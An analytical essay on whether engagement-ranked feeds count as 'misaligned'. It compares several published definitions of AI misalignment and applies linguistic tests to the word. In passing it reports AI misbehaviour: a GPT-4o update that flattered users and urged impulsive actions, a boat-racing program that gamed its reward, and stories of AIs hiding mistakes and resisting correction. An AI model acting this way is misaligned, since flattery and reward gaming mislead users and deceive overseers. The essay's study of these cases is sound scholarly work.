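Their example is a recommender whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, with total value being the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, well-being is extremely hard, and engagement quality and diversity are in between. The designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. The feed starts out chronological or random, with plenty of diversity and well-being.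 The table shows one possible path, with starting values invented to fit this description.

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer gains at first, because a feed with almost no revenue or engagement quality has room to improve, and both the objective and the total value rise. After the second row, the objective keeps rising but the total value falls, eventually below where it started. An operator that looked only at its objective would see steady progress throughout.

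Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in such cases, if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This happens because, as long as some diversity is left, the machine can cut a little more of it and use the freed attention to increase revenue.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which optimizing an incomplete objective is disastrous. The condition is that, for any level of total value, however low, the possible states of the world that are at least that good all lie within a bounded region. Roughly, this means that going too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete objective will push total value down to any given level or below it, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, there is some incomplete objective that a machine can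 optimize fully without total value having to fall.

In the table, the damage is limited because the square of a negative number is positive, so cutting an attribute below zero doesn't free any attention. Under a different constraint, the damage can be unlimited. Suppose the designer values the sum of viewing time and well-being, and the constraint is 2^(viewing time) + 2^(well-being) ≤ 32. With both at 4, the total is 8. Raising viewing time to 4.95 means cutting well-being to 0, for a total of 4.95. Raising it to 4.99996 means cutting well-being to −10, for a total of about −5. Viewing time can never quite reach 5, but a machine that keeps raising it will lower well-being without limit.

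Now suppose that each extra point of viewing time always lowers well-being by exactly one point, with a combined limit of 10. The total stays at 10 however far the machine pushes viewing time, so the incomplete objective does no harm. Leaving something out of an objective therefore isn't enough to make it dangerous. The trade also has to get worse the further it goes. That is plausible for sleep or friendship, but it is an assumption about the world, and the theorem can't provide evidence for it.

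Although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write about a robot and an agent, their proof doesn't assume that the machine wants anything. It requires only a process that pushes the objective toward its maximum, which could be a sorting program, a company or a market. The theorem is therefore the best support in the technical literature for seriously describing things without goals as misaligned.

The theorem makes a strong assumption about how far optimization goes. Employees in Baker's model stop when more effort isn't worth it to them, but the theorem's optimizer never stops. A real feed can only choose among posts that people have written, and users leave. The model also assumes that well-being always competes with the objective for resources. On a service where the most engaging videos are also good for viewers, an operator could improve both for a long time before the trade-off appeared. The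 paper's opening names recommenders as perhaps the clearest case of real harm from misspecified objectives, but the theorem doesn't show how far any real feed has gone in this process.

An operator can also change the objective along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine doesn't waste resources or move too fast, the operator can guarantee improvement by continually updating its objective to the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. In the table, the machine should pursue revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5, and then the operator should stop it. If the machine may waste resources, no objective is safe in the worst case, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the machine off immediately, which gains nothing.

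Operators do change their objectives, as X has done with its weights. But to change them as the theorem recommends, an operator has to know how much well-being is left, and it omitted well-being from the objective because it couldn't measure well-being. Regular revision helps only if the operator gets some information about the missing attributes, for instance from surveys or outside researchers.

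### When training signals took the blame

Something like this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate its answers. The update added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

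A thumbs signal can push training toward flattery without being a bad signal. Suppose a user describes a rash plan and the model can answer honestly or flatter him. With invented ratings, the primary signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Training favors the honest answer until the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary signal, when the two answers tie. Above that, it favors flattery. The weights matter for the same reason as in X's feed, though here they affect the model's habits rather than the next post shown.

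OpenAI's GPT‑4o update could become sycophantic without anyone at the company wanting that. OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave discourage sycophancy. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions. Judged by users' immediate approval, the update was an improvement. In its first statement on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which is the standard complaint about engagement-ranked feeds.

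OpenAI, reporting on its own mistake, describes its findings as an early assessment and writes that several changes "may have played a part". It withdrew all of these changes at once, so the improvement afterwards shows that something in the update was at fault, but not that the thumbs signal was. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without that signal and compare the results.

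A year later, OpenAI investigated a sillier problem more thoroughly. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models started mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. Answers written in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the chatbot, made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so they used the word about 78 times as often as other answers.

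OpenAI then compared answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal meant to encourage nerdiness tended to score the answers with creatures higher. This is better evidence than OpenAI had for the thumbs signal, because the tasks were the same.

The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without that personality. According to OpenAI, a habit rewarded in one situation can spread to others during training, and the company had reused some of the model's answers as examples for further training. It found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

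Under Ngo's classification, the goblins in Nerdy answers came from a faulty reward, and those elsewhere came from how the model generalized. The reused examples don't fit neatly into either category. OpenAI didn't need to settle the classification before it dropped the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so for that model OpenAI had to add an instruction about goblins to its coding tool.

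## What definitions of misaligned AI imply where there is no agent

OpenAI could remove the goblins without deciding whether its models had been misaligned, but judging whether a feed is misaligned requires a definition. The best-known definitions come from people who worry that AI systems could one day overpower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes three of them and finds that they all involve goals or behavior that people don't intend or don't want. He then simplifies misalignment to having undesirable goals. This simplification is good enough for his subject, whether AI agents would try to seize power, but whether a feed counts as misaligned depends on which definition is used.

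Suppose a simple feed uses a model to predict how likely a user is to click each post, and ranks the posts by that probability. The predictions are accurate. The designers wanted to show people posts they would be glad to have seen, but they chose to predict clicks because clicks are easy to record. The table shows invented figures for two posts.

| Post | Chance of a click | Share of clickers who are glad | Chance of a glad click |
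|---|---|---|---|
| "You won't believe what this teacher did" | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| A report that a local school may close | 12% | 75% | 9% |

The feed puts the teacher first. The designers would have put the school first if they had known the figures in the last column.

### What the feed is trying to do

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the narrowest definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018): an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In his example, an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned, because he was trying to get what the other person wanted and was only mistaken about what that was. Alignment in this sense depends on motives, and more knowledge or skill doesn't increase it.

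The feed has no motives. It compares click predictions of 0.30 and 0.12 and puts the item with the higher one first. The fact that it maximizes clicks doesn't show that it is trying to get them. Christiano warns against identifying a system's incentives with the objective that shaped it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible. This comparison applies best to the trained model that predicts clicks. The sorting step isn't trying to do anything, although it does maximize predicted clicks because programmers wrote it that way.

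Christiano also thought the question might be meaningless for systems with very little ability, such as an assistant that can't recognize or communicate with the person it serves. The feed's software seems to be such a case, because it holds records of users' clicks but nothing that represents the designers' wishes.

In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano said that a system is misaligned if it's not trying to do what we want. His definition is more sensibly read as not applying to the feed. Taken literally, it makes the feed misaligned because the feed isn't trying to do anything, but it also makes a toaster misaligned for the same reason. Christiano probably didn't mean to include toasters, since his typical bad case was an AI working at cross purposes with humanity.

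If the feed were an agent that tried to collect clicks for a company that wanted clicks, it would be aligned with the company in Christiano's sense, but it could still be bad for users. Christiano left out the problem of working out what an AI ought to do. He considered a broader definition defensible but thought it would include many problems that were much less urgent and probably needed different techniques. His definition is a decision about what to work on, so it doesn't show that critics are misusing the word when they call feeds misaligned.

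### Undesirable goals

In a forthcoming chapter that Thorstad quotes, Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective". *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann 2022) uses almost the same words, but with "very undesirable". The paper is about AI systems that learn goals, represent them internally and keep pursuing them in situations unlike their training.

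Nobody has shown that the click feed has such a goal, so this definition gives no answer either. It would give an answer for a recommender that planned to change its users' tastes. If the company was happy with the plan, Christiano could call the recommender aligned with its operator, while Ngo and Bales could call its goal misaligned because the goal is bad for people.

Their standard leaves open which humans have to find the goal undesirable, since users, shareholders and advertisers all have human perspectives. It also leaves open how undesirable the goal has to be. Thorstad points out that a system would count as misaligned if it placed only slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Requiring the goal to be "very undesirable" excludes the green tea case, but it doesn't settle how many evenings people would have to waste on a feed before its goal counted as very undesirable.

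### Unintended behavior

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls a system's behavior misaligned if the designers didn't intend it and it results from problems with the system's objectives. If a trading program loses money because it was wrong about a stock, its behavior is unintended but not misaligned. Misaligned behavior is typically competent, and Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

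The click feed fits this description well. Its prediction about the teacher post was correct, but the designers still didn't want that post on top. It is uncertain whether a ranking score counts as one of the system's objectives or is only part of how it works.

On Carlsmith's account, a system plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions whose results rate highly by its objectives, or does something close enough that we can predict its behavior on that assumption. The Go-playing program AlphaGo qualifies, and thermostats and forest fires don't. The feed is somewhere in between. It predicts what a user will do with each post and chooses the posts with the best predicted result, and Carlsmith allows that a system can plan for a single action. But its model of the world covers only clicks. Assuming that the feed wants clicks does predict which post will come first, but so does the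 much weaker assumption that it sorts posts by predicted clicks.

Carlsmith doesn't make planning a condition of misaligned behavior, however. One of his examples is an AI that manages an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a fault in its objectives, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. The feed resembles this AI, so it is probably misaligned by his definition.

He admits that he has no rigorous way to tell when a system's objectives are to blame for its behavior, and says that people could, if necessary, drop the word "alignment" and talk only about unintended behavior. For a feed, that would lose very little, because "the designers didn't mean to favor posts that people regret opening" is already a complete complaint.

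It is harder to say what counts as unintended. Suppose a survey tells the designers that most people regret opening the teacher post, and they leave the feed as it is. Carlsmith considers a similar case where designers expect an AI to seek power in ways they don't want and release it anyway. He counts the behavior as unintended but concedes that this choice isn't very principled. If we treat the feed the same way, it stays misaligned when the company learns of the harm and tolerates it. But it would become aligned if the designers stopped caring whether users were glad and wanted only the clicks.

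Carlsmith cares about planning because a capable planner with the wrong objectives would have reason to gain power and stop people from correcting it. The click feed won't resist if someone rewrites its formula, although people at the company might.

### Goals in a minimal sense

In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) calls an AI system misaligned if it doesn't pursue the goals its designers want it to pursue. He uses a minimal notion of goals from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a goal if saying so helps people predict, understand or control its behavior. This is usually true when the system heads for the same state in many situations and returns to it after a disturbance.

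The click feed passes this test. If someone deletes the teacher post, the next most clickable post takes its place, and if users tire of stories about teachers, retraining shifts the feed to whatever they click instead. It therefore has the goal of getting clicks, in a minimal sense that doesn't require it to want anything.

Dung also has to rule out incompetence, since a chess program that loses because it plays badly isn't misaligned. One of his examples is a program that OpenAI trained to score points in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The program found a spot where it could score more by going around in circles hitting targets than it could have by racing. Dung argues that this wasn't a lack of skill, because racing normally is easier than finding the trick, and a weaker program might have missed it and raced as intended.

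The feed's fault is in its goal. The feed might also lack the ability to predict who will be glad, which is harder than predicting who will click because few users say whether they were glad. But even with perfect predictions of who would be glad, the software would still sort by clicks, because its formula has no place for the new information. Better predictions can also make a feed worse, as they did on the Chinese video platform, where users stayed up later after a more accurate model was introduced.

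The feed can count as misaligned even though it follows its designers' formula exactly. Dung answers a similar objection about ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained to produce answers that human raters approve of. He argues that approval was only a means and that OpenAI really wanted helpful, honest and harmless answers. By the same reasoning, the feed is misaligned because its designers wanted glad users and clicks were only a means.

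Dung mentions social media recommenders in a footnote as a possible example of misalignment, but adds that the example becomes doubtful if the designers' intentions were bad from the start. That doubt would apply if the designers had only ever wanted clicks.

In a later definition, which Thorstad also quotes, Dung says that an aligned model "pursues goals, has values or optimizes an objective function" matching what its designers want. The last option covers the feed even if it has no goals. But it also strengthens the objection, because the designers chose this objective function and wanted it. The feed counts as misaligned only if we compare its formula with what the designers hoped to achieve with it.

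Dung concludes from his examples that misaligned systems tend to be less useful, which gives people less reason to deploy them. This is plausible if a misaligned system is one that fails its designers. But a feed that fails its users can be very useful to a company that sells clicks, so the company still has reason to deploy it.

### LaCroix's three axes

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) starts from the economists' model of a principal who gives a task to an agent. Human agents bring their own values to the job, but LaCroix holds that an AI system has no inherent values, only the objective function that people gave it, so it is an agent only in the economists' sense of doing a task for someone.

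He says an alignment problem can arise whenever the objective function differs from what the principals really want, or whenever the principals and the system have different information. He describes three axes along which things can go wrong.

- **Objectives.** The formula may capture the principals' aims badly. The feed counts clicks and not whether users are glad.
- **Information.** People may be unable to observe or check what the system does. Users of the feed can't see the scores.
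- **Principals.** The people with a stake may want different things. They include users, shareholders, advertisers and the teacher in the headline.

Progress on one axis may not help on another. When X published its feed's weights, outsiders learned how the feed worked, but publishing them didn't change how the feed ranked posts.

LaCroix's main example is predictive policing, in which a police force uses software to decide where to send officers, with the stated aim of reducing crime. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. Neighborhoods with many officers produce many arrests, so the software directs more officers there. The residents of these neighborhoods, who have the most reason to object, have the least access to the system.

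LaCroix argues that it makes no sense to call a complex system aligned without saying with whom. This is the most useful part of his account for judging a feed.

LaCroix's condition about information is less convincing. Suppose a feed showed only posts that people were glad to have seen, but nobody outside the company could inspect it. The feed would meet the condition, although no one would have a complaint about the posts. The information gap makes misalignment harder to detect and correct, but it isn't misalignment in itself.

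LaCroix's claim that programmers supply an AI's values is also too simple for trained systems. Thorstad describes a real case similar to the maze example of Hubinger and colleagues. A program trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests wherever keys were plentiful. LaCroix could reply that the programmers lacked information about what the program had learned, but they still hadn't given it the preference for keys. His claim does hold for the feed's sorting step.

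LaCroix predicts that alignment becomes harder as a system becomes more general, is more widely used and affects more kinds of people. He gives examples, such as AlphaFold, which he considers relatively easy to align because it has the narrow task of predicting the shapes of proteins, but he doesn't test the prediction. A recommender feed would be an interesting test because its task is narrow but it has many users of different kinds.

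He also argues that nobody can measure the degree of misalignment for complex aims, because anyone with a good enough measure could use it as a better objective. This seems wrong for feeds, because a survey can show which of two feeds leaves people happier even if nobody can predict how happy each post will make each user.

### Lerman's functional misalignment

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Kristina Lerman of Indiana University defines "functional misalignment" as a mismatch built into the system itself, whose algorithms pursue one thing while people want, need or value another. Her definition doesn't depend on a principal or a designer's intention, and the mismatch exists even though the systems work as their designers built them to. She proposes three mechanisms for the mismatch.

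1. **Fast reactions dominate the data.** Quick emotional responses are more frequent than considered judgments and more alike from one person to the next. Models can therefore predict them more easily, especially when people have too much to look at.
2. **The system feeds on its own effects.** Users' responses become its next training data, so small early differences can grow large.
3. **Effects add up across a population.** Millions of individually accurate recommendations can together produce outcomes such as hostility between political groups.

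Many people react quickly to the teacher headline in the click feed. Their clicks teach the model to favor similar headlines, and publishers write more of them. Seeing such stories every day may lead the public to think badly of teachers, though no single recommendation would have that effect.

Lerman concludes from this that three popular remedies won't work by themselves. Collecting more click data only adds more of the wrong signal, and better predictions may make things worse. Publishing the algorithm doesn't help much either, since a user who understands why the teacher post is there may still click it. All three points apply to the click feed, whose predictions were accurate from the start.

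The paper presents a framework and a research agenda and contains no new data. Lerman attributes political hostility and poor mental health among teenagers to the same process, but acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes the mental health problems. The MusicLab experiment, which she cites, supports the second mechanism but not the first, because a list that counts downloads can't show that trained models favor fast reactions. To test whether hostility and distress share a cause, researchers could train one group's feed on clicks and another's on ratings users gave a day later. If Lerman is right, the second group should show less of both.

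She also argues that because the feedback loop itself causes the damage, designers can't protect things like diversity and stable preferences by adding them to an engagement objective, and need to limit the loop instead. But in simulations by Carroll and colleagues, added reward terms undid most of the shift in users' tastes, which is evidence against her claim as a general rule. Limits may still be the better policy for real feeds, because their operators can't observe tastes directly.

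The definition is very broad. What people want, what they need and what they value can conflict, as they did for the man who watched three episodes of a murder series. Every recommender has some functional misalignment because no proxy is perfect, including recommenders that nobody complains about. Calling a feed functionally misaligned is therefore informative only if the critic also says how large the mismatch is and how it affects people.

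### Six definitions and one feed

The table applies the definitions to the click feed twice, once for designers who wanted users to be glad and once for designers who wanted only clicks.

| Definition | What it judges | Does it need an agent? | Designers wanted glad users | Designers wanted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | What the system is trying to do, compared with what its operator wants | Yes | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
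| Ngo and Bales | Whether the system's goals are undesirable for humans | It needs real goals | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Carlsmith | Unintended behavior that results from the system's objectives | Unclear | Misaligned, if the score counts as an objective | Not misaligned |
| Dung | Goals, values or objective function, compared with what the designers want | No, minimal goals are enough | Misaligned | Aligned |
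| LaCroix | Objectives, information and principals when people delegate a task | Only in the economists' sense | Misaligned with users and designers | Aligned with designers, misaligned with users |
| Lerman | What the system optimizes, compared with what people want, need or value | No | Misaligned | Misaligned |

Users see the same posts in both cases. Carlsmith's and Dung's answers change because they judge the feed by its designers' intentions, so a company could make its feed aligned by caring less about its users. That result is absurd for a critic who speaks for users, but reasonable for engineers who want to know whether a product does what they intended. Critics of feeds usually speak for users or the public, so LaCroix's or Lerman's definition fits their complaint better.

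The other disagreement is about whether only a system that wants something can be called misaligned. Suppose the company replaced the sorting program with an agent that planned months ahead to make users fond of gossip. The definitions from Christiano and from Ngo and Bales would then apply, and the agent might be misaligned under one and aligned under the other. LaCroix and Lerman would judge the agent much as they judged the sorting program, though the agent might do more harm. Under Hubinger's definition for objectives, the click score would be misaligned even without the replacement, because the definition concerns what a model would do if it fully pursued the score.

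## Literal use, metaphor or a separate sense

Most people who call a feed misaligned have none of these definitions in mind. Suppose a mother says a video app is "misaligned with what my daughter needs." She may mean this the way a mechanic does when he calls a wheel misaligned. She may be picturing the app as a clever machine with the wrong goals, without believing it is one. Or she may be using a technical term she has picked up, which means only that the app selects videos by a measure that doesn't match her daughter's needs.

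Whether the app's lack of goals counts against her claim depends on which of these she means. If she means only that there is a mismatch, the lack of goals is irrelevant, but it matters if she is also predicting that the app will find its way around the parental controls.

### Two ways to mean it literally

The best argument for taking her literally is that "misaligned" names a relation, which can hold between things that have no minds. A wheel can be misaligned with the direction the car is going. In the same way, the order in which the click feed ranks posts can differ from the order that would leave users glad. Economists calculate an angle between what a bonus rewards and what the employer values. On this view, the feed can be misaligned whether or not it has goals.

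But two things are misaligned only if they ought to line up, so a difference between them isn't enough. The feed's order also differs from alphabetical order, and nobody calls it misaligned for that reason. The manufacturer's specifications determine how a wheel should be aligned, but someone has to argue that a feed should suit its users. They might argue that the operator promised this, or that users' interests matter whatever the operator promised. The literal reading therefore doesn't require an agent, but it does require a standard and a reason to apply it.

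Someone could mean literally that a feed is misaligned in the same way as an AI agent with the wrong goals. That claim would probably be false for a program that sorts posts by predicted clicks.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about biology. In *On the Proper Domain of Psychological Predicates*, Figdor (2017) argues that when scientists report that neurons prefer things or that plants decide, we should take them literally by default. If a neuron can literally prefer one stimulus to another, perhaps a ranker can literally prefer clickable posts. According to a review of her later book, *Pieces of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she rejects three other readings of such reports (nonsense, metaphor and technical usage).

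*What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), a reply to the book, argues that most of these reports merely extend senses the words already had, possibly senses that describe only behavior. This fits the feed well, since "the feed prefers clickable posts" is true if it means the feed puts them on top. Figdor's literalism requires more, because she holds that the words refer to the same structures in humans and other things. For the click feed, someone would have to find a structure that a formula and a sorting step share with human wanting, and it is hard to see what that could be.

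### A borrowed picture

People who say that an algorithm "wants you angry" will often take back the "wants" if questioned, but not the complaint. A mechanic who says a car's wheels are misaligned has no such wording to take back. This difference is the best evidence that some talk of misaligned feeds is metaphorical. "Misaligned" also sounds more alarming than "badly designed", and the alarm seems to come from stories about AI systems that turn on the people who built them.

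The psychologists Bowdle and Gentner (2005), in *The Career of Metaphor*, explain how such borrowing works. Their example is "Socrates was a midwife", which comes from Plato. The listener first matches Socrates to the midwife, the student to the mother and the idea to the child, because in both cases one person helps another produce something. The listener then carries over further facts connected to the matched parts. A child develops inside its mother before the midwife arrives, so the listener infers that Socrates helped his students bring out ideas already developing in them. Socrates and midwives also both breathe air, but the listener ignores this because it isn't connected to the rest.

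In the metaphor "the feed is a misaligned AI", the ranking formula corresponds to the AI's goal, the chosen posts to its actions, and the users to the people it should be serving. The feed and the AI both select things that score well on something other than what those people want. In the stories, the AI also knows that people would stop it if they understood, so it hides what it is doing and resists correction. This behavior is closely connected to its having the wrong goal, so a listener is likely to conclude, falsely, that the click feed also hides what it is doing and resists correction.

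Picturing a company or a feed as a person can lead people to the wrong remedy. The blog post *Corporations seem evil because we anthropomorphize them* says that the Coca-Cola company would be a sociopath if it were a neighbor, but that a lawnmower would be one too if it were human. It argues that people who want a company to behave differently should change its incentives rather than appeal to its conscience, because such appeals work on people. Similarly, someone who pictures a feed as a schemer may try to outwit the software, when persuading the people who set its weights would be more useful.

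Not everyone who uses the word means it as a metaphor. An economist who calls a bonus formula misaligned isn't imagining that the formula is cunning, and researchers who compare "value-aligned" with "engagement-aligned" rankings presumably don't think of rankings that way either.

### How a metaphor becomes an ordinary sense

Perhaps these writers are using a sense that began as a metaphor or a technical coinage and has since become ordinary. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu 2025), a survey of the subject, explains that a word with several related senses is polysemous. "Healthy", for example, applies to a dog that is well and to a diet that keeps it well. Polysemy differs from homonymy, in which unrelated meanings share a form, as with the bank of a river and the bank that holds your money. It also differs from one-off uses. If Liu sees her friend John swinging on the monkey bars and calls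 him a gibbon, people understand that he is agile, but "gibbon" doesn't acquire a new sense, because that would take a convention.

Bowdle and Gentner describe how the convention can arise. "Roadblock" presumably once meant only a barrier across a road. People then called fear a roadblock to success and made similar comparisons with other things. Each comparison brought out the same abstract idea, an obstacle to reaching a goal, until that idea became a second meaning of the word. "Gold mine" came to mean a source of something valuable in the same way.

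A metaphor can give a word a second meaning only if the comparison suggests a coherent category. "The sun is a tangerine" does not, because nobody needs a category of things that are round and orange. The category must also lack a word of its own. "An encyclopedia is a silver mine" makes sense, but "silver mine" is unlikely to acquire a second meaning, because "gold mine" already has that meaning.

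"Misaligned" easily meets the condition about coherence, because things that select by a measure that diverges from what someone wants form a useful category, which can include feeds, sales targets and AI agents. It less clearly meets the other condition, since engineers already had "misspecified objective" and economists had "distorted performance measure". But "misspecified" suggests that a designer made a mistake, which isn't true of a company that wanted clicks and got them, and "distorted" fits a measure better than it fits a feed. So there was room for a word that covers all these cases and leaves open who is at fault.

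People infer different things from a word depending on the stage it has reached. Bowdle and Gentner argue that a listener who makes a comparison carries over only selected facts, whereas one who puts a thing in a category assumes that everything true of the category is true of it. If "misaligned" now names a category of mismatches, calling a feed misaligned implies only what is true of all such mismatches. A listener who still hears a comparison with a rogue AI may infer much more.

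Figdor considers the technical reading the strongest rival to her own. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, a blog post about her book, she demands that defenders of the technical reading distinguish the two senses in a principled way that doesn't assume their conclusion. This can be done for feeds, because researchers can look for evidence that a program acts for the sake of a goal, such as giving up clicks now to get more later. That evidence concerns how the system works, so the distinction doesn't assume that software can't have goals.

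### Can the word be paraphrased away?

One way to test the three readings is to replace "misaligned" with "optimizes X, which diverges from Y" and see whether anything goes missing.

| Original | Paraphrase | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| The feed is misaligned with its users. | The feed optimizes predicted clicks, which diverge from what users are glad to have seen. | Only the alarm |
| The loss function is misaligned. | Training optimizes this loss, which diverges from what the designers intend. | Nothing |
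| The assistant is misaligned, so it hid its mistakes from the testers. | The assistant optimizes high ratings, which diverge from honest work, so it hid its mistakes from the testers. | The reason it hid them |
| The feed is misaligned, so it will find a way around the new rule. | The feed optimizes predicted clicks, which diverge from what users are glad to have seen, so it will find a way around the new rule. | The reason to expect this |

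A loss function doesn't optimize anything, so its paraphrase needs a new subject. This is an advantage, because the speaker has to name the process that uses the measure.

In the last two rows, the conclusion after "so" no longer follows, because a program can maximize ratings without knowing that testers exist, and a ranker can maximize clicks without noticing a rule. The missing reason might be true of the assistant, which may have understood what the testers would do, but no such reason is available for the click feed. So the plain complaint about the feed isn't a metaphor, while the prediction depends on one. The test can't separate the literal relation from the technical sense, because people who favor either would accept the paraphrase.

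The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar proposal in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A researcher who does this has assumed what he ought to show, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised him to call the main loop G0034 instead and see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 did some part of understanding.

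Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes this passage and finds the same habit in later talk about AI. An IBM executive said that the company's Watson program could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and a founder of DeepMind explained what the goal of AlphaGo was. Mitchell argues that such words can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how the experts themselves think, even if the scientists mean them as shorthand and know that Watson doesn't read as people do.

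McDermott's advice works for feeds too. If we call the ranking score G0034, we can still say that the software puts posts with a high G0034 on top, that G0034 depends only on the chance of a click, and that four in five people who click the top post aren't glad they did. This complaint is as strong as before, but it no longer suggests a motive, so it doesn't support the claim that "the feed's goal is to waste your time."

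Calling something "misaligned" can also assume what needs explaining, because the word sounds like a finding even when nobody has measured anything. Flattering names have the same problem, as when an operator labels its click score "relevance" without giving any evidence that it measures relevance. Mitchell makes this point about AI benchmarks. A program can do well on a test of "reading comprehension" by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions, and headlines then announce that computers read better than people.

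### Can one sentence cover a loss function and an agent?

Linguists look for separate senses by using a word once where it would need two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "light" in its entry on ambiguity. Colors and feathers can each be light, but "the colors and the feathers are light" sounds like a joke, because "light" would have to mean both "pale" and "not heavy". This kind of oddness is usually called zeugma.

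Here are some sentences to try by ear.

- The loss function and the agent it trained are both misaligned with what the designers wanted.
- The bonus scheme and the recommender are both misaligned with customers' interests.
- My front wheels and my loss function are misaligned.

The sentences about the agent and the bonus scheme sound fine, but the one about the wheels sounds like a joke. This suggests that a single sense covers loss functions, bonuses, recommenders and agents, and that the mechanic's sense is a different one. That supports people who say that a feed is literally misaligned, but it weakens their favorite comparison. If the mother calls the app misaligned in the same sense as a bonus scheme, she isn't quite using the word as her mechanic does.

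A different test suggests that "misaligned" has two senses. If a word has two senses, a sentence that looks like a contradiction can be true. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward, but someone standing by a river could say it truthfully. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is false, because "aunt" has one meaning that covers both sides of the family. "The feed is misaligned, but it isn't misaligned: it ranks by the wrong measure, but it isn't trying to do anything" is clumsy, but a reader who knows the AI literature can understand it.

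Both results make sense if "misaligned" works like "dog", which can mean any member of the species or only a male. A breeder can therefore say that one of her dogs isn't a dog but a bitch. According to the encyclopedia's entry, the tests have trouble with such words because the narrow meaning lies inside the broad one. "Misaligned" may likewise have a broad sense, in which whatever a process selects for diverges from a standard, and a narrow sense reserved for agents with the wrong goals. An agent with the wrong goals is misaligned in both senses, so a single sentence can call both the agent and a loss function misaligned.

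These judgments are shaky. Liu points out that a sentence can sound odd for reasons unrelated to the word being tested. The sentence about the wheels may be funny only because people rarely discuss wheels and loss functions together. A sentence can also sound normal even though a word in it seems to be used in two senses. "The book is interesting but weighs two kilos" is good English, though the contents are interesting and the paper is heavy. Moldovan reports that the philosopher Emanuel Viebahn has argued that several tests of this kind are unreliable for polysemy. Ratings of such sentences from a few hundred people, half of them readers of AI research, would be better evidence than one author's judgment.

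### Which conclusions carry over from agents?

Defenders of the broad usage can reply to McDermott that using the same word for a feed and a dangerous AI brings out a structure the two really share. Brette argues this way about large corporations in a blog post, *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*. He denies that a corporation has goals in a human sense, but says it uses all available means to maximize a criterion that may not match human values, exactly as in the stories about AI. He keeps the word but dismisses the fear of evil machines as "an anthropomorphic distraction".

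The value of this answer depends on how much of the structure the feed shares. The table lists some things people expect of an agent with the wrong goals, alongside what they can expect of two kinds of recommender.

| Expected of an agent with the wrong goals | Feed that ranks by the next reaction | Recommender that learns from months of engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Better predictions don't remove the fault | Holds | Holds |
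| Pursuing the objective further can make things worse | Holds if the objective omits something that competes with it | Holds on the same condition |
| It finds ways to score that nobody planned | Mostly fails, because it only orders existing posts | Can hold, as when simulated recommenders learned to change users' tastes |
| It behaves well in tests and badly afterward | Fails | No evidence |
| It resists attempts to change its objective | Fails | No evidence |

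If feeds were misaligned in the full sense applied to AI agents, every row would hold. For the simple feed, only the rows that need just a process and a measure hold. Brette's phrase "all available means" shows the difference, because the simple feed's only means is ranking some posts above others. The inference test therefore counts against the literal agent sense for this feed and supports a separate, thinner one. The answer is less clear for the other recommender, so two critics can disagree because they have different software in mind.

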